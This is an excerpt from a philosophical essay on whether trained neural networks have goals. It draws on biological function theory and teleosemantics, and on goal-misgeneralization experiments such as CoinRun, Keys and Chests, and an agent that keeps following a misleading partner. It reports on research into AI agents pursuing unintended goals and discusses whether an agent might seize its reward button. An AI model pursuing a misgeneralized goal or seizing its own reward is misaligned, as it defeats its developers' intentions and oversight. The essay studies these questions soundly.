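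Fodor objected in 1996 that selection cannot distinguish features that necessarily go together, such as having three sides and having three angles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if two features have the same causal powers, they are plausibly one property under two names, so there is no question of which was selected for. In AlexNet's training, for example, lowering the loss on a photograph and raising the probability of its correct label are the same change. The problem remains for other pairs, which coincide only because of how the engineers chose the training data.

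### Effects in a chain

Sober's distinction does not separate the effects in a causal chain, because each effect helped to cause the next. Karen Neander (1995) gives the example of a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Better food improves its health and vigour, so it leaves more offspring. All of these effects helped the gene spread, so selection favoured the gene for all of them. The same is true of the frog, and would be true even if half the small, dark, moving things in the pond were inedible.

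Millikan starts from the system that uses the detector's signal. The frog's prey-catching system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so she concludes that the signal is about frog food. But a meal did the frog no good if the fly carried a fatal infection or a crow stood next to the frog, so critics ask why the signal is not about uninfected food with no crow nearby.

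Paul Pietroski raised a different objection in 1992 with a story about creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red. The mutation spreads only because this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the brain state is about the absence of snorf, even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of it and would willingly join a group of them around a red flag.

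Neander starts instead from the mechanism that produces the signal. Selection can favour a mechanism only for dispositions it has. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but has never responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for detecting food. The system's function is to respond to small, dark, moving things. This account gives the more natural verdict about the kimu, that its brain state is about red, but it also means that the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. The frog can still make mistakes, though they are rarer and odder. For instance, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

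Some philosophers do not choose between the candidates. Nicholas Agar combines them into "small, dark, moving food", while Daniel Dennett thinks the indeterminacy is harmless. That may be reasonable for frogs, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what a trained network will do when features that occurred together in training appear separately.

### A coin at the end of the level

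Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced a video game called CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1000 steps. Only taking the coin earns a reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used the game to find out what an agent learns when two possible goals coincide. They trained networks on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The networks saw only the pixels on the screen. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The team then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random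 accessible place. The agents still avoided the hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

The result depended heavily on the coin always being in the same place during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went past it far less often, and they did so even less when more levels had a randomly placed coin.

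It is harder to measure how completely the original agents ignored the coin, because any agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it less often than that, even after training with the coin always at the end. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the result on 50,000 levels, using a different scoring method. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. They suggest that the small difference came from the trained agent avoiding monsters and lava, and they show the agent repeatedly jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind the agent. The agents may be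 slightly attracted to the coin, but running right explains nearly all their behaviour.

Reaching the end wall is another candidate besides "run right", since the coin lay beside that wall in training. Each CoinRun network has an actor output, which chooses actions, and a critic output, which estimates future reward and so helps determine which actions training reinforces. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The team then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there.

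The actor had therefore learned to go right, and the critic had learned to rate the wall highly. The experiment is still a standard illustration of goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That description fits the critic better than the actor, which did not stop there when it could go further.

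CoinRun mixes the problem of coinciding features with the problem of chains, but another of the team's games, Keys and Chests, isolates the problem of chains. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an extra key was always useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Under Sober's distinction, collecting keys doesn't count as a side effect, because it helped to cause the reward in training.

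### How often the features have to separate

Two per cent is not a general threshold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and pursuing the wrong goal reduces the agent's reward in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. In practice, training stops within some $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop at an agent with the wrong goal.

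Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simple maze games, varying $\alpha$ from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, agents kept misgeneralizing until the cheese was elsewhere in around 10 per cent of the levels. The figure was about the same in a version of Keys and Chests. In the third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. The researchers also tried training methods that repeatedly select the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. With these methods, 1 per cent was also enough in the corner game, because the agent trained on the rare levels far more often than it would have by chance.

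These results are a problem for inferring an agent's goal from what caused its rewards. When the cheese lay away from the corner in 1 per cent of the levels, agents that went for the cheese earned more in those levels than agents that went for the corner. Ordinary training still produced corner-seekers, even though its history included cases in which only the cheese earned the reward.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point as a lemma: if the training situations do not distinguish the training objective from a substantially different goal, training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in new situations. Like the argument about $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, the lemma shows only that this is possible. Which goal the agent acquires depends on what networks of its kind learn most easily.

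Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured that tendency in mazes where the agent had to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 108 agents on one such goal or on two in succession, with 3 million steps for each. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, trying all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. Training on a red cross, for example, did not determine whether an agent should choose a red ring or a black cross, yet the agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

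Shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a salience $s$, which determines how fast an agent comes to value it. In a simplified version of their model, without the terms for confusing one feature with another, an agent that starts with no preferences and trains fully on one goal will value another object in the proportion

$$\frac{V(\text{other object})}{V(\text{goal})} = \frac{\text{sum of } s^2 \text{ over the features they share}}{\text{sum of } s^2 \text{ over the goal's features}}$$

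If shape is twice as salient as colour, training on a red cross makes a black cross worth 4/5 as much as the goal and a red ring worth 1/5. The reward fixes only the total, and salience determines how that total divides. Training likewise fixed only the sum of two weights in the three-weight network. The division varies between tasks. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, preferring colour to shape.

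Earlier training changes the division too. In the two-stage agents, the values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer brought reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued the new feature of the second goal much less than it otherwise would have. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red rings should therefore value rings less than one trained on black diamonds and then red rings, although both were rewarded for the same objects in the second stage. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so any single comparison could be due to chance, but the pattern holds across many pairs of goals.

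### Coin, direction or reward

Sober's distinction rules out one candidate for what training selected the CoinRun agent for. Arriving at the wall earned no reward, so there was selection of agents that arrive at the wall but not selection for arriving there. The sight of the wall may still have been a useful cue that guided the agent to the coin. Three candidates remain, and they form a chain in which going right led to the coin and the coin led to the reward.

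The argument for "get the coin" is that the game rewarded only touching the coin. Millikan's approach leads to the same answer, since running right succeeded in training only because a coin lay at the end. But this answer has the same problem as in the kimu example. The agent's function, or the content of one of its internal states, would concern coins, which the agent hardly distinguishes from empty space.

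Neander's approach favours "go right". Her principle needs some adjustment for gradient descent, which can build a sensitivity that was not there before. But training cannot have retained a network for responding to the coin if the network never came to respond to it. The evidence from the critic and from the agent jumping at the wall supports this answer, but it concerns only the finished agent. A network might respond to the coin early in training and lose the response once running right was enough, in which case coin-seeking would still be part of the agent's history.

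The CoinRun networks received only pixels, so "get reward" is the least plausible description of what the agent responds to. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a better test, using an agent that can observe its own rewards. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes, gaining reward for the correct next sphere and losing reward for a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent could observe that it was losing reward, yet it kept following and lost more and more, although doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1. Training did not produce an agent that stops following when its rewards turn negative, whatever it did select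 for.

The follow-up by Armstrong and colleagues shows that the training rewards alone do little to identify the intended goal. Their company's proprietary method used the rewards from training and images from the new levels, but no reward information from those levels. It produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin. In the version that worked best, a person who knew what the game's designers wanted looked at a picture illustrating each hypothesis and picked the coin. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

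A selected-effects theorist could say that the three candidates do not compete. On this view, the antelope's gene has the function of changing the haemoglobin, thereby increasing oxygen uptake, and so on through to reproduction. Similarly, the CoinRun agent has the function of going right, thereby getting the coin, and thereby raising the reward. When someone moves the coin, the agent still goes right but usually fails to get the coin or raise the reward. This description is accurate, but it doesn't identify which effect is the agent's goal. Carolyn Price has proposed principles for finding the one correct function of each trait. Berent Enç agrees that theories of content need a determinate function but doubts that her principles provide one.

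### Is "lowering the loss" an empty function?

The argument from selection to goals identifies a part's function with the last effect in the chain, which for a network is lowering the loss. A critic may reply that this is uninformative. Natural selection favours every trait it does by way of reproduction, so hearts, kidneys and eyelids would all have the function of reproduction, and we would learn nothing about hearts from that. Saying that every part of a network has the function of lowering the loss seems just as uninformative.

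Within a single network, the critic is mostly right. Some parts of AlexNet may detect edges and others pandas, and both lower the loss. They differ in how they lower it, that is, in the earlier links of the causal chain. Describing a part as lowering the loss excludes parts that never affected the loss, but it doesn't distinguish among the rest.

The chain of effects ends in reproduction for both frogs and antelopes, but it ends in different effects for different networks. AlexNet's training lowered a measure of wrong labels, DQN's raised a game score, and the CoinRun agent's raised the number of coins it collected. "It lowers the loss" sounds empty only because it leaves out what the loss measures. An engineer who knows what it measures can infer a good deal about what each network can do in conditions like those of its training.

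Once the objective is spelled out, however, it includes too much to describe the agent's goal. If the CoinRun agent's goal were to collect the coin that earns the reward, it would probably turn back for a coin it had passed, but it does not. A defender can instead claim that collecting coins is only the agent's function, which it now fails to perform, but then the claim no longer predicts where the agent will go.

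The argument also needs a reason to favour the last link. Under its third premise, whatever selection favoured a system for doing is a goal of that system. Selection favoured the CoinRun agent for going right, getting the coin and getting the reward. Taken literally, the premise therefore gives the agent three goals, which conflict when the coin isn't at the end of the level. Biology offers no precedent for favouring the last link. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution optimised people for genetic fitness, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about maximising the number of their descendants.

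## From having a function to having a goal

Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a behaviour's function can differ from its goal. His example was freshwater plankton, which rise and sink each day. He claimed that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lamps, and that its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. If Wright is correct, the argument's third premise, that a system's goal is whatever selection favoured it for doing, fails even for some behaviour that has both a function and a goal.

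Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts the biological details and thinks the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators. He accepts Wright's conclusion for effects that merely occur together, as dim light and safety do here, but questions it when one effect causes the other. If a behaviour reaches its goal and reaching the goal then brings a benefit, selection favoured the behaviour because of both effects, so a biologist can always choose to call the goal the function. The CoinRun agent's run to the right is part of such a causal chain, so its running past a moved coin does not refute the premise.

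Hearts show more simply that having a goal takes more than having a function, even for something active. Okasha remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is. This might be because antlers don't do anything, but hearts are active all the time and have no goal either. Glaciers are also active, and Butlin mentions them as things that interact with their surroundings although nothing could count as their doing so correctly.

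### Learning to act on a signal

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that the missing ingredient was learning. On his account, behaviour is action when thought governs it, and this requires three things of a system:

1. It has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. It learns to produce a certain kind of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

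An exploring bird pecks at a red pellet and finds it good to eat. Its visual system enters a particular state whenever red pellets are in view, and after a few such meals that state makes the bird peck. The connection formed because the state was a reliable sign of red pellets. For Dretske, the state has thereby come to represent the pellets, and the bird pecks for a reason, however simple.

The learning requirement excludes hearts and thermostats. A thermostat has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but only because a manufacturer wired it that way. Dretske's example of something that fails the requirement was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer because of how it evolved. Daniel Dennett asked in 1991 why learning should produce agents when evolution and design do not. Butlin admits that a full answer would take more work,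 but suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into making it.

Butlin's own objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet meets all three, since it learned to output "panda" in response to an internal pattern because that pattern correlates with pandas, yet it does not seem to pursue anything. (Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because a product of design cannot be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in neural networks.)

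Someone could reply that AlexNet does act, in a minimal way, when it labels a picture. The objection would then rest on intuition alone, so Butlin looks for a difference in training that could support it. AlexNet's answers don't affect what it sees next, so none of them can be a step towards anything later. If it labels a panda "gibbon", the training program corrects the error and supplies the same next photograph it would have supplied after any other answer.

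Butlin therefore proposes what he calls the instrumental view. An entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive to instrumental value, the process must use information about how outputs lead from one input to the next, and it must function to promote a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction, such as a game. This definition of agency includes the notion of a function, so on this view a system can have a goal only if the process that shaped it has a function.

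### How credit travels back from a reward

Suppose a game has two rooms. In the first room, the player can walk through a door, which earns nothing. In the second, the player can open a box, which earns 10 points and ends the game. A program that learns in the way DQN does keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it calculates the temporal-difference error:

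$$R + \gamma \, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for slightly less. The error is the estimate based on this reward and the new situation, minus the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the program changes its old estimate by half the error.

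Both estimates start at 0. In the first episode, walking through the door earns no points and leads to a room where the best estimate is still 0, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Opening the box gives an error of 10 − 0 = 10, which raises its estimate to 5. In the second episode, the door leads to a room where the best estimate is now 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for the door rises to 2.25, although walking through it has never earned a point. The estimate for the box rises to 7.5.

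| After episode | Estimate for the door | Estimate for the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Many | 9 | 10 |

If the first room also had a lever that paid 3 points at once and ended the game, the estimate for the lever would start at 0 and could never exceed 3. After the third episode the estimate for the door is 4.5, so a program that takes the action with the highest estimate would choose the door. It would do so because of where the door leads, which is the kind of behaviour Butlin calls instrumental.

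The discount factor has to be above zero for this to happen. If $\gamma$ is 0, the second room has no effect on the door's estimate, which stays at 0 forever. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the estimate climbs to 1, which is still lower than the lever's. Programs with either setting would end up pulling the lever every time, but only the one with 0.1 learned in a way that takes account of what follows from its actions. On Butlin's view, it seems, only that program is an agent.

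Programs can be sensitive to instrumental value without calculating this error. In Monte Carlo control, a program plays many complete games, records the total reward that followed each action, and averages the totals. It keeps no record of which room led to which, but it still credits the door for the box. Another program, R-Max, learns a table of where each action leads and what reward each situation brings, then works out the best sequence several moves ahead. Butlin counts both as agents, but excludes a program that plans with a map supplied by its programmer, because it has not learned anything.

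On Butlin's account, a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally doesn't have a goal either, because pulling one machine's lever does not change what the program faces next. The network that learned to go left rather than right, which gave the closest match between training and the equation for natural selection, was solving this kind of problem. If Butlin is right, the training that most resembles natural selection can produce a system with no goal, because a function becomes a goal only through a feature of the feedback that such training can lack.

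### The sense in which reward is the goal

Butlin argues that DQN has greater reward as its goal because of what its training history can explain. AlexNet's history explains why it has a particular combination of weights, by citing what such combinations did. DQN's history also explains individual outputs, by citing what outputs of that kind tend to contribute to the score over a game. This second kind of explanation applies to the whole system, because only the whole system plays games, whereas functions belong to its parts. The goal sets a standard for each action, and by that standard pulling the lever is a mistake even though it earns 3 points.

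This repairs the argument's third premise for networks whose learning was sensitive to instrumental value. Their goal is greater reward, which is the training objective. But Butlin warns that he is not describing "what it is for a person to have a goal in mind", or what psychologists mean when they contrast an animal's goal-directed behaviour with its habits.

The second part of the warning is important for predicting a network's behaviour. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson tests for habits by changing how much an animal values an outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then separately conditions it to dislike that food. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson classes the pressing as a habit.

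The two-room program fails a version of this test. Suppose it has finished learning, with estimates of 9 for the door, 10 for the box and 3 for the lever. Someone empties the box and starts the program in the second room many times, until its estimate for the box has dropped to about 0. Back in the first room, the door's estimate is still 9, because nothing has happened there to change it, so the program walks through the door. The error is now −9, and the estimate drops to 4.5. That is still more than the lever's 3, so the program makes the same useless trip again. The door's estimate then falls to 2.25, and the program pulls the lever the next time. A program that plans with a learned map, as R-Max does, would pull the lever as soon as it had corrected its entry for the box.

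Both programs have greater reward as their goal in Butlin's sense, yet they behave differently once the reward moves. Two other agents presumably had this goal too: the one in Shah and colleagues' experiment that kept following a misleading partner as its observed rewards turned negative, and the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Attributing the goal to these agents identifies what would count as success for them, but it is little help in predicting what they will do.

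### What the test implies for language models

In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. During that training, a wrong guess has no effect on the words that come next, because those are already in the text. People later generate whole pages with the model by adding each word it produces to the input for the next, which hides this feature of its training. The model's outputs now affect its later inputs, but it has never learned to take advantage of this. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar contrast between a predictor that receives feedback after every prediction in training and a game player that needs thousands of intermediate steps before it earns a reward.

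Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before they output one, which looks more like planning. Butlin denies that this makes them agents, since they do not choose a sentence for its effect on the input they receive next. In his view, a chatbot would be an agent if it predicted how a user would respond to a remark, evaluated the resulting conversation, and chose its remarks accordingly.

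Reinforcement learning changes the conclusion even without such a chatbot. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and 0 for a wrong one. It is right 90 per cent of the time when it begins by writing out the first step of the working, and 40 per cent of the time when it begins with a bare number. The opening words receive no reward by themselves, but the model continues from them, and training makes the more useful opening more probable.

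According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a 2024 paper by Butlin argues that chatbots trained on human ratings are agents at the level of single words, although their training scores each response separately and not the whole conversation. If a model asks the user a clarifying question, for example, this training rewards the question only according to its immediate rating, and not for the better answer it makes possible a turn later.

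Developers now also reinforce language models on tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a faulty program. The model issues a command, the computer's response becomes part of its next input, and the model receives a reward at the end if the repaired program passes its tests. Listing the files in a folder does not repair the program, but it may be necessary for finding the fault, just as the door was necessary for reaching the box. This training meets Butlin's condition over the whole task, so his 2022 conclusion about pure predictors does not apply to models trained this way.

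It is harder to say what goal such a model has. "Greater reward" means passing tests in one task, a correct proof in another and a high rating in a third. Most of the model's dispositions also come from earlier training on predicting text. Butlin thinks systems become agents gradually, as learning of the right kind explains more of their outputs. On that view, one answer from a language model might contain some words that count as actions and others that hardly do.

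The 2024 paper also undermines the view that a system's goals are its training objectives. It discusses a simulated town with 25 characters, each made up of a language model, a store of written memories and a list of aims. One character, whose aim was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event. The party was this character's goal, but it was not part of the underlying network's training objective. Butlin accepts that these systems are agents, because their memories and reflections let them get better at choosing useful actions. He denies only that the characters *desire* the party. He thinks a desire normally forms through processes that fit a creature's aims together, such as common rewards and frustration when the aims conflict, whereas the designers wrote these characters' aims down.

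### Optimized for one thing, optimizing for another

Alignment researchers usually mean something different by a network's goal. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay that began as a talk in 2019, distinguishes being optimized for an objective from optimizing for it. Manufacturers have thoroughly optimized bottle caps for sealing bottles, but the caps don't pursue any goal. Evolution optimized people for replication, and people do pursue goals, but if they cared about replication itself, far more of them would donate sperm and eggs.

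The essay applies the distinction to an imaginary agent that has learned to find the exit of a maze, where every exit door was red. Its trainers stop changing its weights and put it in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. It may still go to the doors, bump into walls, or reliably go to the red objects. In the last case, it is tempting to say that its goal was to reach red things, although it was always rewarded for reaching the door. Alignment researchers would call reaching red things its mesa-objective.

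On Butlin's view, an agent of this last kind has greater reward as its goal and fails to achieve it in the new mazes, whereas on the view in *Utility ≠ Reward*, its goal is red things and it succeeds. Both descriptions can be true, because Butlin's concerns the standard set by the agent's history, while the other concerns what the agent's present way of choosing actions leads it to, which an engineer needs to know when deciding whether to release it.

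*Utility ≠ Reward* also argues that the reward *could not* be the agent's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no access to. Training normally uses the reward only to adjust the weights between one action and the next, so the agent chooses each action without access to it. The claim that the agent lacks access is correct for most networks. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, also observes that a reward arriving after the network has processed an input makes no difference to how the network processed it. He adds that in some systems past rewards are among the inputs and can affect later actions.

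The second half is doubtful. A person can work for posthumous fame they will never experience, because they can think about it in advance. A network could likewise represent reward without ever receiving it as an input, and use that representation to choose its actions. Whether any particular network does so is an empirical question, and according to the essay, nobody yet has a good way to make the idea of an internal goal precise. Researchers can infer a system's goals from the outcomes it reliably produces or examine its internal workings, and the essay favors the second approach.

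### What a reward does during training

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) goes further and denies that a reward expresses a goal at all. When a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to that action, which were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out that the button controls its rewards, Turner sees no reason to expect it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened computations about the button. He calls a system a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward, and he thinks training is unlikely to produce one.

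Turner rejects the reply that trained agents must pursue reward because training selects for agents that get a lot of it. He argues that evolution is already a counterexample to inferring "pursues X" from "selected for X", and that training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. Sober would call some of that selection *of* rather than selection *for*. But his distinction doesn't support the reply, since networks can come to value things that training selected only in the weaker sense, as the CoinRun critic did with the end wall.

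This refutes the inference but, as Turner acknowledges, does not show that trained systems do not pursue reward. His positive account is more speculative. It describes weight changes in terms of thoughts about rubbish and bins, and he is unsure that the description fits. He also thinks that some people value reward for its own sake, and that a system already guided by expectations of reward could become more so with training.

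Turner's claim depends on the learning method, and in a note added in 2023 he restricts it to policy-gradient methods that do not learn a model of the environment. The two-room program is one of the strongest cases for treating reward as a goal, because its estimates approach the true values and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Even there, the result depends on the program trying every action. If it pulls the lever first and then always takes the action with the highest estimate, its estimate for the door stays at 0, so it keeps collecting 3 points and never discovers the 10. Turner similarly argues that no learning process forces people to travel across the world for a drug they have never tried.

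Programs that search ahead fit the claim least well. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* points out that systems like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, contain a search procedure that directly maximizes reward. R-Max does this too, but it maximizes reward as estimated by its learned table, so an error in the table would make it pursue something else. Given such differences, *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends calling a trained network a "policy", a neutral term for a way of choosing actions, because "agent" assumes what one should be trying to find out.

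### Whether goal attributions state facts

Evolutionary psychologists often say that organisms execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness. A worker honeybee, for example, eats eggs that other workers have laid. Biologists sometimes explain this by saying that the bee wants the queen's offspring to survive instead, but Okasha points out that the bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for this to be literally true. The bee "does not really want anything", and hormones drive its behaviour. Describing the bee as having a goal is still useful as a metaphor if everyone understands "goal" to mean the behaviour's evolutionary function.

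The third premise is true if "goal" has this metaphorical sense, because it then means only that the function is what selection favoured. The argument would then justify speaking of a network *as if* it wanted a low loss, as we speak of the bee. We could not conclude that the network contains anything like a desire for a low loss, or that it will find new ways of lowering the loss when the old ones fail.

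Competent behaviour is not enough to show that an animal has a goal, either. *Portia* spiders take long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they seem to survey the route before setting out. But Okasha reports experiments in which they turned out to be following a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision. Someone who assumed the spiders were planning would wrongly predict their behaviour where the lines were misleading. Okasha still thinks some animals probably have goals in the full sense. Scrub jays, for instance, delay hiding food while other birds are watching, and the researchers who studied them argue that this behaviour can't be explained without beliefs and desires.

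Treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if its traits evolved to serve the same overall end, a condition Okasha calls unity of purpose. Every evening, a parasitic fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a sheep may eat them both. The rest of the ant's behaviour keeps it alive, so a biologist who assumed that the ant had a single goal would misunderstand what they saw. Training that adjusts every weight to lower the same loss should produce considerable unity. But the CoinRun network's actor and critic, which training adjusts by different standards, diverged at the end wall. A language model trained first on text and then on rewards may be even less unified.

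Okasha suspects that people project goals onto many natural processes that have little in common. A tadpole growing into a frog and a salmon returning to its native stream both reach an endpoint despite disturbances, but by quite different mechanisms. If there is an objective fact about goals, he thinks it probably concerns an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. Such a state would explain how a salmon can be heading for a stream that has dried up, which we can't explain by describing where the salmon actually arrives. Similarly, an agent trained on CoinRun could be looking for a coin in a level that has none, but only if some state inside it represents coins.

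## What a network's goal representation is about

Suppose an agent trained on CoinRun contains a state that represents its goal and makes it search each level until it finds that goal. Engineers could locate the state, measure it and switch it off, and still not know whether it represents coins, round yellow things or reward. Labelling it "coin" would only record their opinion, which might be wrong.

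Thoughts raise the same puzzle. An English sentence has its meaning because English speakers interpret it, but Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that thoughts cannot all get their meaning this way, because each would need a further thought to interpret it, without end. He defends teleosemantics, a family of theories in which what an inner state represents depends on what the state, or the mechanism that makes or uses it, is supposed to do. Most defenders hold that past selection determines this function, even though it seems to follow that an exact duplicate of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would have no thoughts.

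### Why misrepresentation needs a norm

A cruder theory holds that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. Cats usually cause this state in her, but this time a fox did. On this theory, the state represents "a cat or a small fox", so Joan has made no mistake. Any other error would disappear in the same way, because each new cause would become part of the content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A state that could never be wrong would hardly represent anything, so a theory of content needs a standard that the actual causes can fail to meet.

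Functions provide a standard for misrepresentation, since a thing can fail to perform its function. Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If a person's mental state has the function of indicating cats, it misrepresents when a fox triggers it.

Joan's belief is a descriptive representation, which is supposed to match the world. A desire is a directive representation, which is supposed to bring something about. A crude theory on which a desire is for whatever it causes would fail for the same reason. It would imply that an agent that set out for a coin and hit a wall had wanted "a coin or a wall", and that no agent could ever fail to get what it wanted.

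### Producers and consumers

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Papineau follows Millikan in distinguishing the producer of a signal, here the monkey that calls, from its consumer, the monkey that responds. He holds that the consumer's response determines the signal's content. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle overhead, so the call that prompts it to look up means "eagle". More generally, if the consumer responds with behaviour $B$ and has the function of achieving an end $E$, the signal represents the condition under which $B$ leads to $E$. Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its muscles.

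On this view, the call's meaning doesn't depend on what usually triggers it. Suppose a needless glance upward harms a monkey by 1 unit and ignoring a real eagle harms it by 100. Calling then reduces expected harm whenever the chance of an eagle is above 1 in 101, so clouds and aeroplanes might cause nearly all the calls. The calls would still mean "eagle", because false alarms contributed nothing to the benefits for which selection preserved the call. The same would presumably hold for a network trained to detect eagles with a loss that penalised a miss 100 times as heavily as a false alarm.

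A false belief can also be useful by luck, as when someone who wrongly expects rain takes an umbrella and it keeps off the spray from a burst water pipe. Kingsbury explains in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that, because of such cases, Millikan doesn't claim that a belief must be true to be useful. Millikan identifies a belief's content with part of what she calls the Normal conditions for its function. These are the conditions that appear in the least detailed full explanation of how states of this kind have historically done their job. The explanation of how beliefs about rain have kept people dry includes rain but not burst pipes.

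Neander instead looks to what the producer of a state can respond to, as she does with the frog. Papineau thinks she does this because she mistakenly assumes that a healthy animal's parts cannot malfunction merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. He also has an answer to the story of the kimu, whose response to red happens to keep them away from predators. If the brain state only triggers that response, he sees nothing odd in saying that it represents safety. If the kimu's visual system also helped them find apples and avoid blood, all these uses would require redness, and the state might well represent red. By the same reasoning, a state that many parts of a network use for different tasks should have a content close to what it detects, while the content of a state with a single use may be specific to that use.

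Neander's emphasis on the producer of a representation cannot carry over to desires unchanged. A lack of water causes thirst, but thirst is a desire for water. To find out what a directive state such as a desire is about, one has to look at its effects. Some signals both describe and direct. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where the nectar is and directs them to fly there. A state in a network could likewise both register a door and send the agent towards it.

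### Whether every desire is for reproduction

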